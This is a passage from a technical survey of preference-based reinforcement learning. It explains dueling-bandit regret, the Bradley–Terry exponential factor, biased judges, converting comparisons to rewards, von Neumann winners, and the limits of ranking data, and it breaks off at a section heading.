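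The learner incurs the most regret when it tries to determine which of two poor, nearly equal policies is better. Suppose two policies have returns of 0 and 0.01 while the best has 3. The better of the two wins with probability 0.5025, so the learner needs about 160,000 duels to tell them apart, at a regret of about 3 each. Yue and colleagues point out that a knockout tournament can get stuck comparing such a pair. A tournament is sensible if all comparisons incur the same regret, but here the learner should drop both policies without finding out which is worse.

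A duel between the best policy and itself adds no regret and gives the learner no information. To achieve low regret, the learner must eventually stop exploring and run such duels almost all the time.

Yue and colleagues also define *weak regret*, which counts only the better option in each pair. Under weak regret, a learner that has found the best policy could keep testing it against very bad ones without adding any regret. This measure makes sense if a user can ignore the worse result, but not if both policies treat real patients.

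### Dueling RL

When the options are policies, there are usually far too many to test individually. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2^100 ways to assign an action to each state at each step. The judge also sees only one run of each policy, so a good policy can lose because of an unlucky run.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, deal with this by assuming that a few features describe everything the judge cares about. For a delivery robot, the features of a run might be the number of parcels delivered, the minutes of delay and whether the robot broke anything. The learner knows these d features, written φ(τ) for a trajectory τ. The return is a weighted sum of them, ⟨φ(τ), w⟩, and the learner has to find the weights w. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model:

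P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(⟨φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), w⟩).

One duel therefore provides information about all policies, including those the learner has never run. The features may describe the run as a whole, so the return need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps. For example, a second breakage doesn't change the value of the feature "broke anything". The best policy may then depend on the history, which Pacchiano and colleagues allow for.

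If the learner already knows the transition probabilities, each round works as follows:

1. **Estimate the weights.** The learner finds the weights that make the judge's past choices most probable, with a small penalty for large weights.
2. **Build a confidence set.** It keeps every set of weights that is close enough to the estimate. How close depends on the data. If past duels often involved different numbers of parcels but similar delays, the set allows only a small error in the weight on parcels but a large one in the weight on delay. With high probability, the true weights stay in the set throughout training.
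3. **Find the policies that could still be best.** For each policy, the learner computes the average features over its possible runs. It excludes a policy if some other policy's estimated lead over it is larger than the uncertainty about that lead.
4. **Choose the duel.** Among the remaining policies, it picks the two whose difference in average features is most uncertain given the past duels.
5. **Run both policies** and record which trajectory the judge prefers.

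Suppose the learner has estimated the gaps between the three policies above correctly, but knows only that each estimate is within 2 of the true value. The worst policy trails the best by 3, so the learner eliminates it. The second trails by only 1, so it stays. Each duel between the remaining two adds 0.5 to the regret, whereas a duel involving the worst policy would add 1.5 or 2. Once the uncertainty falls below 1, only the best policy remains, and the learner duels it against itself.

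The rule in step 4 chooses a pair of policies for its uncertainty, without considering how much worse they may be than the best policy. This works because step 3 almost certainly keeps the best policy among the candidates, and no candidate can be worse than it by more than about twice the uncertainty about their difference. The chosen pair is at least that uncertain, so a duel involving a much worse policy is also informative. With only d weights to learn, the learner cannot keep finding large uncertainties for long.

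Ignoring logarithmic factors and the sizes of the features and weights, the regret after T duels is at most of order

κ · d · √T.

The √T means the average regret per duel shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many duels. The bound's dependence on T and on d, the number of weights, is close to the best possible, since known lower bounds for similar problems also grow as d√T. The factor κ measures how flat the logistic curve gets, and it can be very large. The theorem's bound does not depend on the number of states, although the abstract gives a looser version that does. The length of a run can still affect the bound through the size of the features, for example if they count events over the whole run.

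If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, it has to estimate them from its runs. It then allows extra uncertainty for policies that rely on actions it has rarely tried. For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, this adds terms of order

H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) · S√(AdT).

With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 3 features, these come to about 1,550√T, compared with 3κ√T for learning the weights. Both figures omit constants, but learning how the world works could easily require more runs than learning what the judge wants.

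### Algorithms that can be run

Steps 3 and 4 of Dueling RL compare policies across the whole policy class, which is infeasible for 2^100 policies. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, note that it is unclear how to implement the algorithm, and that several later ones have the same problem. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise calls an earlier algorithm for trajectory comparisons infeasible, because its computation grows exponentially with the state space. The regret bound for Dueling RL is still useful because it shows that the comparisons contain enough information to find a good policy, although it does not provide a practical way to find one.

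A simple alternative is to explore at random. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over transition probabilities and rewards. In each round, the algorithm draws two models of the world from this distribution. It computes the best policy for each by value iteration, which works backward from the last step, and duels the two policies. Early on, the models differ a lot, so the policies do too. As the distribution narrows, both policies converge to the best one. The algorithm doesn't have to compare policies with one another to choose which two to duel, so it runs easily on small problems.

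Novoseller and colleagues gave what they believe was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. With S states and A actions, the regret over T time steps grows as S√(2AT log A). The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not cover any particular finite number of steps. It also assumes that the return is the sum of per-step rewards and that the judge's preference probability is a linear function of the return difference. Because a linear function has a constant slope, the analysis avoids κ, but the linearity assumption rules out Bradley–Terry judges.

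In simulations on small tasks, the algorithm performed nearly as well as one that saw the numeric reward at every step, even with Bradley–Terry judges. One of these tasks was RiverSwim, a six-state problem in which a mediocre policy is easier to find than the best one. Most versions of the algorithm did better there with a somewhat noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one, because the noise helped them escape the mediocre policy.

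For larger problems, Pavlovic and colleagues credit Wu and Sun (2023) with the first efficient algorithm. The algorithm also explores at random, by adding noise to its estimates. It applies to *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features. Linearity is a strong assumption because the number of features needed can grow with the number of states.

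Pavlovic and colleagues replace it with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are. They assume, roughly, that rewards and transitions change smoothly between similar pairs. Their algorithm, PROSTO, estimates the rewards from the comparisons and the transitions from the runs. It then adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more where it has less data. Two independent draws of the noise produce the two policies for the duel. The running time is polynomial in the number of duels.

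This generality makes the guarantee much weaker. For a common family of kernels called Matérn kernels, let ν be the smoothness, n the number of dimensions of the state–action space, and b = 1 + 2ν/n. For large T, the regret grows as

T^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))),

multiplied by κ and a power of the length of the runs. For very smooth functions the exponent approaches 1/2. If ν = n, it is 5/6, and halving the average regret takes 64 times as many duels instead of four. If ν = n/2, it takes 4,096 times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues do prove that the average regret goes to zero, but nobody could afford that many judgments. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

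### When one option nearly always wins

The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all possible return differences x, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. If the judge prefers the first option with probability p, the slope is p(1 − p). For equal returns the slope is 1/4, so κ is at least 4. In the example with returns of 3, 2 and 0, the largest difference is 3 and κ is about 22. If the largest difference were 10, κ would be about 22,000.

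A flat curve makes each label less informative about the size of the gap. To estimate a return difference with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 100/(p(1 − p)) duels. That is 400 duels if the returns are equal, but 2.2 million if they differ by 10.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies options whose rewards lie between −S and S, where S is now a bound on the reward. The largest possible difference is 2S, so κ is about e^(2S). Several earlier algorithms for rewards that are linear in d features have regret bounds of order κd√T. With S = 5 and d = 10, and ignoring constants, such a bound is about 220,000√T. Always picking the worst option gives a regret of only 10T, so the bound guarantees nothing better than that until the learner has run about 485 million duels.

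Trajectories make this worse. Pavlovic and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so the returns of two H-step runs can differ by up to H, and κ is about e^H. For runs of just 20 steps, κ is about 485 million.

The learner rarely needs to measure a large gap precisely. If an option has lost 50 duels in a row, the learner can drop it without knowing how much worse it is. As the learner improves, it increasingly compares options that are close to the best and to each other, where the slope is near 1/4. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) traces the exponential factor to proofs that use the smallest possible slope for every duel instead of the slope at the options being compared.

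Ben Yahmed and colleagues use these local slopes for general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, first finds the reward function f that best fits the past duels, along with all the others that fit nearly as well. It then picks the pair of options x and x′ with the highest value of

f(x) + f(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where ω(x, x′) is the largest disagreement among the well-fitting functions about the difference in reward between x and x′. The first two terms favour good options, and ω favours informative comparisons. Since ω is zero when an option duels itself, the algorithm tries different options until it has little left to learn.

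In the proof, using the slope at the best pair instead of the slope at the current pair introduces an error, but the error is large only if the current pair has high regret. Adding up the rounds gives an inequality of the form R ≤ a + b√R for the total regret R. It follows that R is at most of order a + b², and κ appears only in b². For linear rewards, the result is

d√T + κd³.

The part that grows with T no longer contains κ. It matches the known lower bound of order d√T and grows at the same rate as a standard bound for a learner that observes rewards directly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards.

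This is true only in the long run, which can take a very large number of duels. With S = 5 and d = 10, κd³ is about 22 million, and it remains the larger term until about 5 trillion duels. But the new bound falls below 10T after about 2.2 million duels instead of 485 million. The simulations are more encouraging than either bound. Over 2,000 duels among 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than almost all of the existing algorithms, and about the same as one that also avoids the dependence on κ. For linear and kernel rewards, GINOP takes about as much computation as earlier methods, but running it efficiently on more general classes is an open problem.

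The result also covers only bandits, where the learner picks the options directly. With trajectories, chance can produce a lopsided pair even when both policies are good, so the same argument may not work. PROSTO's bound still contains κ. Even for bandits, some recent bounds, including the one in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), keep a similar factor in the leading term.

### Several imperfect judges

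So far, all the comparisons have come from one judge whose choices follow the true return. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M judges who may each be biased. In each of T episodes, the learner runs one policy of its choice and one fixed reference policy, and every judge compares the same two trajectories. Each judge's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but the differences must add up to at most ω over all the episodes. Random mistakes that an ideal judge would also make don't count towards ω.

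If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the return is linear in known features, the regret grows as

√(T/M) + ω,

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. Extra judges average out random mistakes, which reduces the first term, but they don't reduce the second, because all the judges may share the same bias. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

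Pooling the labels and treating them as unbiased can do much worse, with regret of order ω√T. Over 10,000 episodes with 25 judges and ω = 20, pooling could lead to a regret of about 2,000, compared with about 40 for Shi and colleagues' algorithm. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, where a small bias could do the most damage.

However, ω = 20 over 10,000 episodes means each judge's probabilities are off by only 0.2 percentage points on average. If every judge is off by 5 points in the wrong direction in every episode, ω is 500, and going from 25 judges to 100 reduces the bound only from 520 to 510. If the bias per episode never shrinks, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret goes to zero. The learner must also choose an upper limit for ω in advance, and the guarantee can fail if the true value is higher.

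Shi and colleagues measure regret in the probability of beating the reference policy. This differs from return because a policy that usually wins but occasionally fails disastrously can have a high win rate and a low average return. They state that the linear case leads to efficiently solvable convex problems, while more general cases may need approximations.

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the bound gains another term that grows as √T. More judges don't shrink this term, because extra opinions about the same run provide no more information about those probabilities.

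## Turning comparisons into rewards, and preferences that no reward can express

Most dueling algorithms are designed specifically for comparisons, but Wang and colleagues show that a learner can often convert comparisons into approximate rewards and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm instead. The conversion works only if the judge's choices depend on a return through a link function that the learner knows. Either assumption can fail, and if no return fits the judge's choices, "best policy" needs a new definition.

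### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues call their method the preference-to-reward interface. It starts by running a random policy once and keeping the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed reference. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. Whenever the ordinary algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface works as follows:

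1. If all the candidates nearly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀, it returns that difference without consulting the judge.
2. Otherwise, it has the judge compare τ with τ₀ many times and records how often the judge prefers τ.
3. It inverts the link function to turn this fraction into a return difference.
4. It discards the candidates that fit the new estimate badly, and returns the estimate as the reward.

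Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge prefers τ to τ₀ in 73 of 100 comparisons. The log-odds, log(0.73/0.27), are about 1, and the algorithm receives this value as the reward for τ. If the judge prefers τ in only 12 of 100, the reward is about −2. Every reward is measured relative to τ₀, but this does not change which policy is best.

The estimates contain small errors, but many algorithms tolerate them. For example, any algorithm with a guarantee for a small, finite set of states and actions tolerates reward errors of order ε/H, where H is the number of steps and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one.

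The interface needs no more episodes than the ordinary algorithm would need with real rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most

d²/(α²g²).

Here g is the reward error the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over all possible return differences. d measures how complicated the reward function might be. If the reward is linear in some known features, d is roughly the number of features. The interface asks the judge about at most roughly d trajectories, and the rest of the formula is the number of repetitions for each one.

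Wang and colleagues also apply the interface to single steps, where the judge compares two state-action pairs. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, their bounds are about 20,000 episodes and a million comparisons. If the reward depends on only three known features, the number of comparisons falls to about 23,000. A simple reward therefore reduces the comparisons needed, even in a complicated environment that still takes many episodes.

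Two other ways to convert comparisons into rewards are more obvious. The learner could consult the judge about every trajectory, but the judge's workload would grow with the length of training. Or it could learn the whole reward function before training starts, but that requires examples of all the behaviour that might matter, and Wang and colleagues point out that collecting them is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. The interface avoids this step by leaving exploration to the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

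The number of comparisons needed is still a serious problem for long runs. It grows as κ², because the slope α is 1/κ, where κ is the constant from the regret bounds for duels. If complete runs can differ in return by 10, then 1/α² is about 485 million. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a finer analysis could replace α with the slope near the trajectories actually compared. Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since done something similar for bandits, but not for trajectories.

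Repeating a comparison is also less useful with people than with a simulated judge. The calculation assumes independent answers, but someone who has just compared two clips will probably give the same answer again. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt themselves about a related scheme, in which one person ranks many copies of the same two items. Asking 100 different people would avoid the problem. But the fraction would then measure how much people disagree as well as how often each of them errs, and there is no reason to expect one link function to describe both.

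### What the learner must know about the link function

Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with unlimited comparisons and only two possible link functions. In their example, a task can end in one of three outcomes. The judge prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. Two different explanations fit these numbers:

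| Link function | Return of outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Straight line that bends at a difference of 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Suppose the agent can either take outcome 2 for certain or accept a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. (The paper prints these two probabilities the other way round, which would make the certain outcome better in both cases.) The gamble averages −0.024 under the logistic curve and 0.005 under the bent line, so the agent should refuse it under the first and accept it under the second. Further comparisons of these outcomes cannot show which case applies.

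In this example the wrong choice loses only about 1 percent of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, but the loss can be larger with a more unusual link function. Suppose that a preference of 0.7 corresponds to a return difference of 0.1, 0.8 to a difference of 1, and 0.903 to a difference of 1.1. A gamble with an 80 percent chance of outcome 1 then averages −0.12, while under the logistic curve it averages 0.40.

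The learner needs to know the shape of the link function, but not its scale. If actions have deterministic outcomes, even the shape doesn't matter, because the learner only has to find the trajectory the judge ranks highest. With more outcomes to compare, the learner could also rule out some shapes, because for any three outcomes A, B and C, the return difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

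Their other impossibility result concerns a link function whose slope can be zero, as with a judge who never errs. The interface then can't invert the link function to recover the difference in return, because the judge picks the higher return 100 percent of the time whether the difference is 0.5 or 5. The order of the outcomes alone may not determine the best policy, as in the earlier choice between a safe route and a gamble.

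### Preferences that form a cycle

Both results assume that the judge's choices come from some return. No return fits a cycle, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their labels gives a cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3.

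Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to enough of these labels gives A, B and C almost equal scores, and chance determines which comes out slightly ahead. An agent that maximises the score will still choose that option every time, even though two-thirds of the judges would prefer the same alternative to it.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, offers several definitions of a winner. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option, but the cycle has none. A *Copeland winner* beats the most other options, and a *Borda winner* is most likely to beat a randomly chosen option. All three options in the cycle tie under the Copeland and Borda definitions.

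Another problem with the Copeland and Borda definitions, noted by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, is that adding copies of an option can change the winner. If someone adds an exact copy of B to the cycle, A beats two options while B, its copy and C beat only one each, so A wins under both definitions even though nothing about A has changed. This matters in reinforcement learning because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

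### The von Neumann winner

Dudík and colleagues propose to let the winner be random. A *von Neumann winner* is a probability distribution over policies that beats or ties every single policy. If w(a) is the probability of choosing policy a, and P(a, b) is the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a, then the definition requires

Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every policy b.

In other words, a policy drawn from the distribution wins at least half of its duels against any fixed opponent.

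Such a distribution always exists. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the judge's preferred policy wins, both players have the same options, so neither has a built-in advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that some randomized strategy wins at least half the time, whatever the opponent does. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Adding copies of a policy does not affect the outcome.

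In the symmetric cycle, the von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Against an opponent who always plays A, it draws when it plays A, has the worse option when it plays B, and has the better option when it plays C. The advantage from C cancels the disadvantage from B, and the same balance holds against an opponent who always plays B or always plays C.

The answer is less intuitive when the margins are unequal. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The margins are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A and B each get 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, and C gets 2/3. A has by far the best average record, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank it first. But C beats A, so a player who chose A too often would lose to an opponent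 who always plays C.

The guarantee covers how often the winner wins, but not by how much. The winner can therefore be a bad choice even when a return function explains the judge's choices. Suppose a safe policy always has return 2, while a risky one has return 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. A Bradley–Terry judge who compares single runs prefers the risky policy's run only 47 percent of the time, so the von Neumann winner always plays the safe one. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if both a return explains the judge's choices and the environment involves no chance.

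### Finding the winner with two players, or one

Wang and colleagues turn the definition into a learning method by having two players act in separate copies of the environment, without seeing each other. At the end, the judge compares the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred trajectory receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At any Nash equilibrium of this game, both strategies are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

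If the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, existing algorithms can solve the game. Each player needs an algorithm that can handle rewards that change between episodes, because the opponent keeps changing. For S states and A actions, the number of episodes is of order S²AH³/ε², with one comparison per episode. The bound does not contain α because the players use wins directly instead of inverting a link function. The number of episodes can still be very large in larger problems. For environments that are linear in d features, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. If the judge's preference depends on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with a bound on the number of samples but not on the computing time.

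Earlier work left open whether a single learner could find the von Neumann winner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can do this by playing against itself. The proof uses the symmetry of the game. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they face the same problem in every round and make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical, so only one needs to be trained.

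The resulting algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), runs the current policy, compares the new trajectory with each of the last 10 to 100 trajectories, and uses the fraction of these comparisons that it wins as its reward. SPO divides this reward equally among the steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It doesn't require training a reward model, but each trajectory needs many comparisons, so SPO is practical mainly when a program or another model does the judging.

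When preferences are cyclic, the policy may never converge. If the agent mostly plays A, C wins most often, so the policy moves towards C. Then B does best, and then A again. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies used in training approaches the von Neumann winner. But their practical version returns the single policy that performs best on validation data, and with cyclic preferences another policy may well beat it.

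All the judges in these experiments were programs. In a test with three options and three simulated groups of judges, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while an agent with a reward model usually ended up choosing the same option every time. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a flat surface, and the judge preferred positions further around a circle, so every direction lost to the next one around the circle. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles, as the theory predicts.

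SPO also did well on a task without cyclic preferences, in which the agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the run below a limit. SPO learned to do this, while the agent with a reward model often struggled. But that reward model scored each step from the current state and action alone. A model that scored whole runs could represent this goal, so the result is evidence only against per-step rewards.

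When the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many labels, which cancels some of the noise, whereas SPO uses each set of labels once. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned model of preferences between pairs might close this gap.

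### Consistent goals that no reward expresses

Some preferences without cycles also cannot be expressed by any reward. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give the example of a tie-breaking rule. Suppose a hospital robot should minimise the expected number of injuries, and consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. A reward would have to trade injuries against minutes saved at some fixed rate. At any such rate, a large enough time saving would outweigh a tiny increase in expected injuries, which the rule forbids.

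Another of their examples is a rule about unacceptable risk. If a policy has any chance of causing a particular disaster, only the size of that chance matters in judging the policy.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem states exactly when a reward can express preferences over random outcomes. The preferences must rank every pair and contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must never change which is better. And if B lies between A and C, some random mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. The tie-breaking rule violates only the last condition. The rule about unacceptable risk violates both that condition and the one on mixing, because two policies that differ in quality become equally bad once each has the same chance of disaster.

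Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists under weaker conditions, which both rules satisfy. The judge must rank everything without cycles, and mixing may turn a preference into a tie but must not reverse it. If mixing can reverse a preference, there may be no optimal policy. In their counterexample, the best plan at the start, when the agent considers all the ways a run might go, is to avoid a certain action. Once the run has started in a particular way, the best plan is to take that action, so no policy is best throughout.

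In practice, these examples may not be a strong reason to give up rewards. In any one finite environment, a large enough penalty for injuries leads to the same best policy as the tie-breaking rule, although no single penalty works in every environment.

Even if a reward exists, it may apply only to whole trajectories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow any ordering of trajectories, so the best policy may depend on the entire history so far. A reward that depends only on the current situation requires a further assumption about the judge.

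### When the judge cannot choose

A judge may also decline to rank two options. Suppose one taxi ride is fast but rough, another is slow but gentle, and a third is slow and rough. The third is clearly the worst, but a judge might have no preference between the other two, even if the fast ride became slightly faster. That improvement would have broken an exact tie, so a lack of preference need not mean that the judge values the two rides equally.

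*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) describes such a judge with a *partial order* over trajectories, which has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. Representing this order takes several numbers per trajectory, because single numbers can always be ranked. In the taxi example, one number might stand for speed and another for comfort, and the judge prefers a ride only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

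Any partial order over finitely many trajectories has such a representation, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. Drago and colleagues give a faster method that uses as many numbers as there are trajectories in the largest group in which the judge cannot rank any two, which could be far more than necessary.

The representation doesn't specify how much better one trajectory is than another, so it may not determine which policy is better. Drago and colleagues therefore count one policy as dominating another only if it does at least as well under *every* set of values that fits the ranking. This is easy to check for a complete ranking. The dominant policy must have at least as high a chance of producing the best trajectory, one of the best two, and so on down the list. For a partial order, the same condition must hold for every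 complete ranking that agrees with it. There can be an enormous number of these rankings, and Drago and colleagues know of no efficient test.

They also show how to check whether per-step rewards can represent the judge's preferences. Their method searches for values that match the ranking and for rewards whose sums come as close to those values as possible. If the remaining squared error η is zero, the rewards represent the preferences exactly. Otherwise, for a complete ranking with values between 0 and 1, using the rewards loses at most 2√η in value.

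For example, suppose a cooking robot can add salt to a soup at either of two steps, and its state does not record whether it has already added any. The judge wants salt added exactly once. If a soup salted once is worth 1 and any other soup is worth 0, the closest per-step rewards give all four possible runs a total of 0.5, so they do not favor salting once over salting twice. The squared error is 1 and the bound on the loss is 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Recording in the state whether the soup has been salted would solve the problem.

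### Learning from "I can't compare these"

Most methods discard pairs that the judge cannot compare, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer, alongside preferring the first trajectory, preferring the second, and finding them equally good. This answer is useful because it shows where the judge's objectives conflict.

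Their model extends Bradley–Terry to several objectives. It gives each of the four answers a score and makes the answer's probability proportional to e raised to that score. The scores for the two preferences are plus and minus half the sum of the differences between the trajectories on all the objectives. The score for "incomparable" increases with the spread of those differences, which is large when one trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The score for "equally good" is constant.

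With two objectives and plausible settings (a conflict weight of 1, a constant of 1 for "equally good" and a base score of 0 for "incomparable"), the model gives these probabilities:

| Advantage of the first trajectory | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on both objectives | Prefers the first | 0.84 |
| 3 on one, −3 on the other | Incomparable | 0.94 |
| 0 on both | Equally good | 0.48 |

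Letting the judge answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Training a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards is a convex problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. The 2026 paper proves that no model that behaves sensibly in these cases can keep this property once there are two or more objectives. Training can therefore get stuck on a poor solution, and the paper's bound on the resulting error grows as the judge answers "incomparable" more often.

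Unlimited answers from a suitable range of pairs determine the sum of the objectives, so the learner can always find the best policy for equal weights, but they may not reveal the separate objectives. With two objectives, the answers also determine each objective, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same answers.

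This affects the search for *Pareto optimal* policies, which no other policy improves on for one objective without doing worse on another. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, this may be only approximately true when the weights are far from equal, and with more than three, the paper offers no useful guarantee for such weights.

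The method also assumes researchers know how many objectives there are, and that a judge who answers "incomparable" has noticed a real conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may give this answer because the question is ambiguous or they lack information. A model trained on such answers would learn conflicts that don't exist. The only demonstration is in a small grid world, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work with people.

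### Are cycles preferences, disagreement or noise?

A cycle in a dataset is weak evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences. If three options are equally good and the data contains one label per pair, the labels form a cycle 25 percent of the time. With a Bradley–Terry judge and options whose returns are 2, 1 and 0, they still form one 13 percent of the time. Language-model datasets have one judgment per pair, so they should contain many cycles that are only noise. A reward model correctly smooths these over, and SPO's weaker results with flipped labels show that avoiding a reward model can hurt performance.

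Repeated comparisons can distinguish real cycles from noise. If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, any cycle in the majorities disappears with enough labels, while a real cycle persists. Dudík and colleagues report that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice, so some cycles probably persist. But the cycles in Swamy and colleagues' experiments were artificial, and it is unclear how often real cycles matter for robots or language models.

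A cycle that persists in the pooled labels but not in any one person's answers reflects disagreement between people. The von Neumann winner then gives each group what it wants some of the time. A chatbot would usually do better to learn what each group wants and answer accordingly, since a user who prefers short answers is poorly served by getting them a third of the time. Dudík and colleagues allow for this by letting the policy depend on information about the user.

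The case for the von Neumann winner is stronger when one policy must serve everybody, as with traffic-light timing, or when the system cannot tell users apart. In these cases, a reward model would favour one group more or less by accident. But the von Neumann winner counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so it could seriously harm a minority to please a majority slightly. For a single judge and a few hundred labels, the better default seems to be to assume that a return explains the preferences and treat cycles as mistakes.

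## What comparisons leave out when the learner cannot tell situations apart

Even if a return explains every choice the judge makes, comparisons may not determine the best policy. When a policy can respond to each situation separately, knowing which option is best in each one is enough to find the best policy. But a policy that must act the same way in several situations may have to do worse in one to do better in another. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, and a single comparison shows only which option the judge prefers.

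Similar trade-offs occur in language-model training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's overall fit to the comparisons improved, but its fit got worse on 27 percent of the tracked examples.

### One strategy for three queries

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example with three queries and three strategies for answering them. The model cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The table shows one version. A strategy's rank score is the sum of its points across the queries, with 2 points where it is best, 1 where it is second, and 0 where it is last.

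| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total return | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C has the highest total return because it is nearly as good as A on the first two queries and much better on the third. But A has the highest rank score. C is not the best strategy for any single query, and the rankings don't show how close it comes.

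A better algorithm would not help, because a learner that sees only rankings cannot tell whether C's return on query 3 is 0.5 or 0.1. With an error-free judge, each query's ranking would be the same in both cases, but if the return were 0.1, C's total would be 1.9 and A would be the best choice. If the model could recognise query 3, the rankings alone would be enough to find the best policy, which uses A for the first two queries and B for the third, for a total of 3.

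The rank score matters because standard reward models follow it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda scores (their average probability of beating another option). In the example, Borda scores give the same order as the rank score, so the reward model would choose A.

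Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an option with a higher Borda score, which is its actual win rate averaged over its opponents, also gets a higher fitted score. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise moving its score slightly up or down would improve the fit. An option's predicted average win rate rises with its fitted score, so the fitted scores and Borda scores rank the options in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give every option any score, and opponents drawn from the same distribution for every option.

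### How large the loss can be

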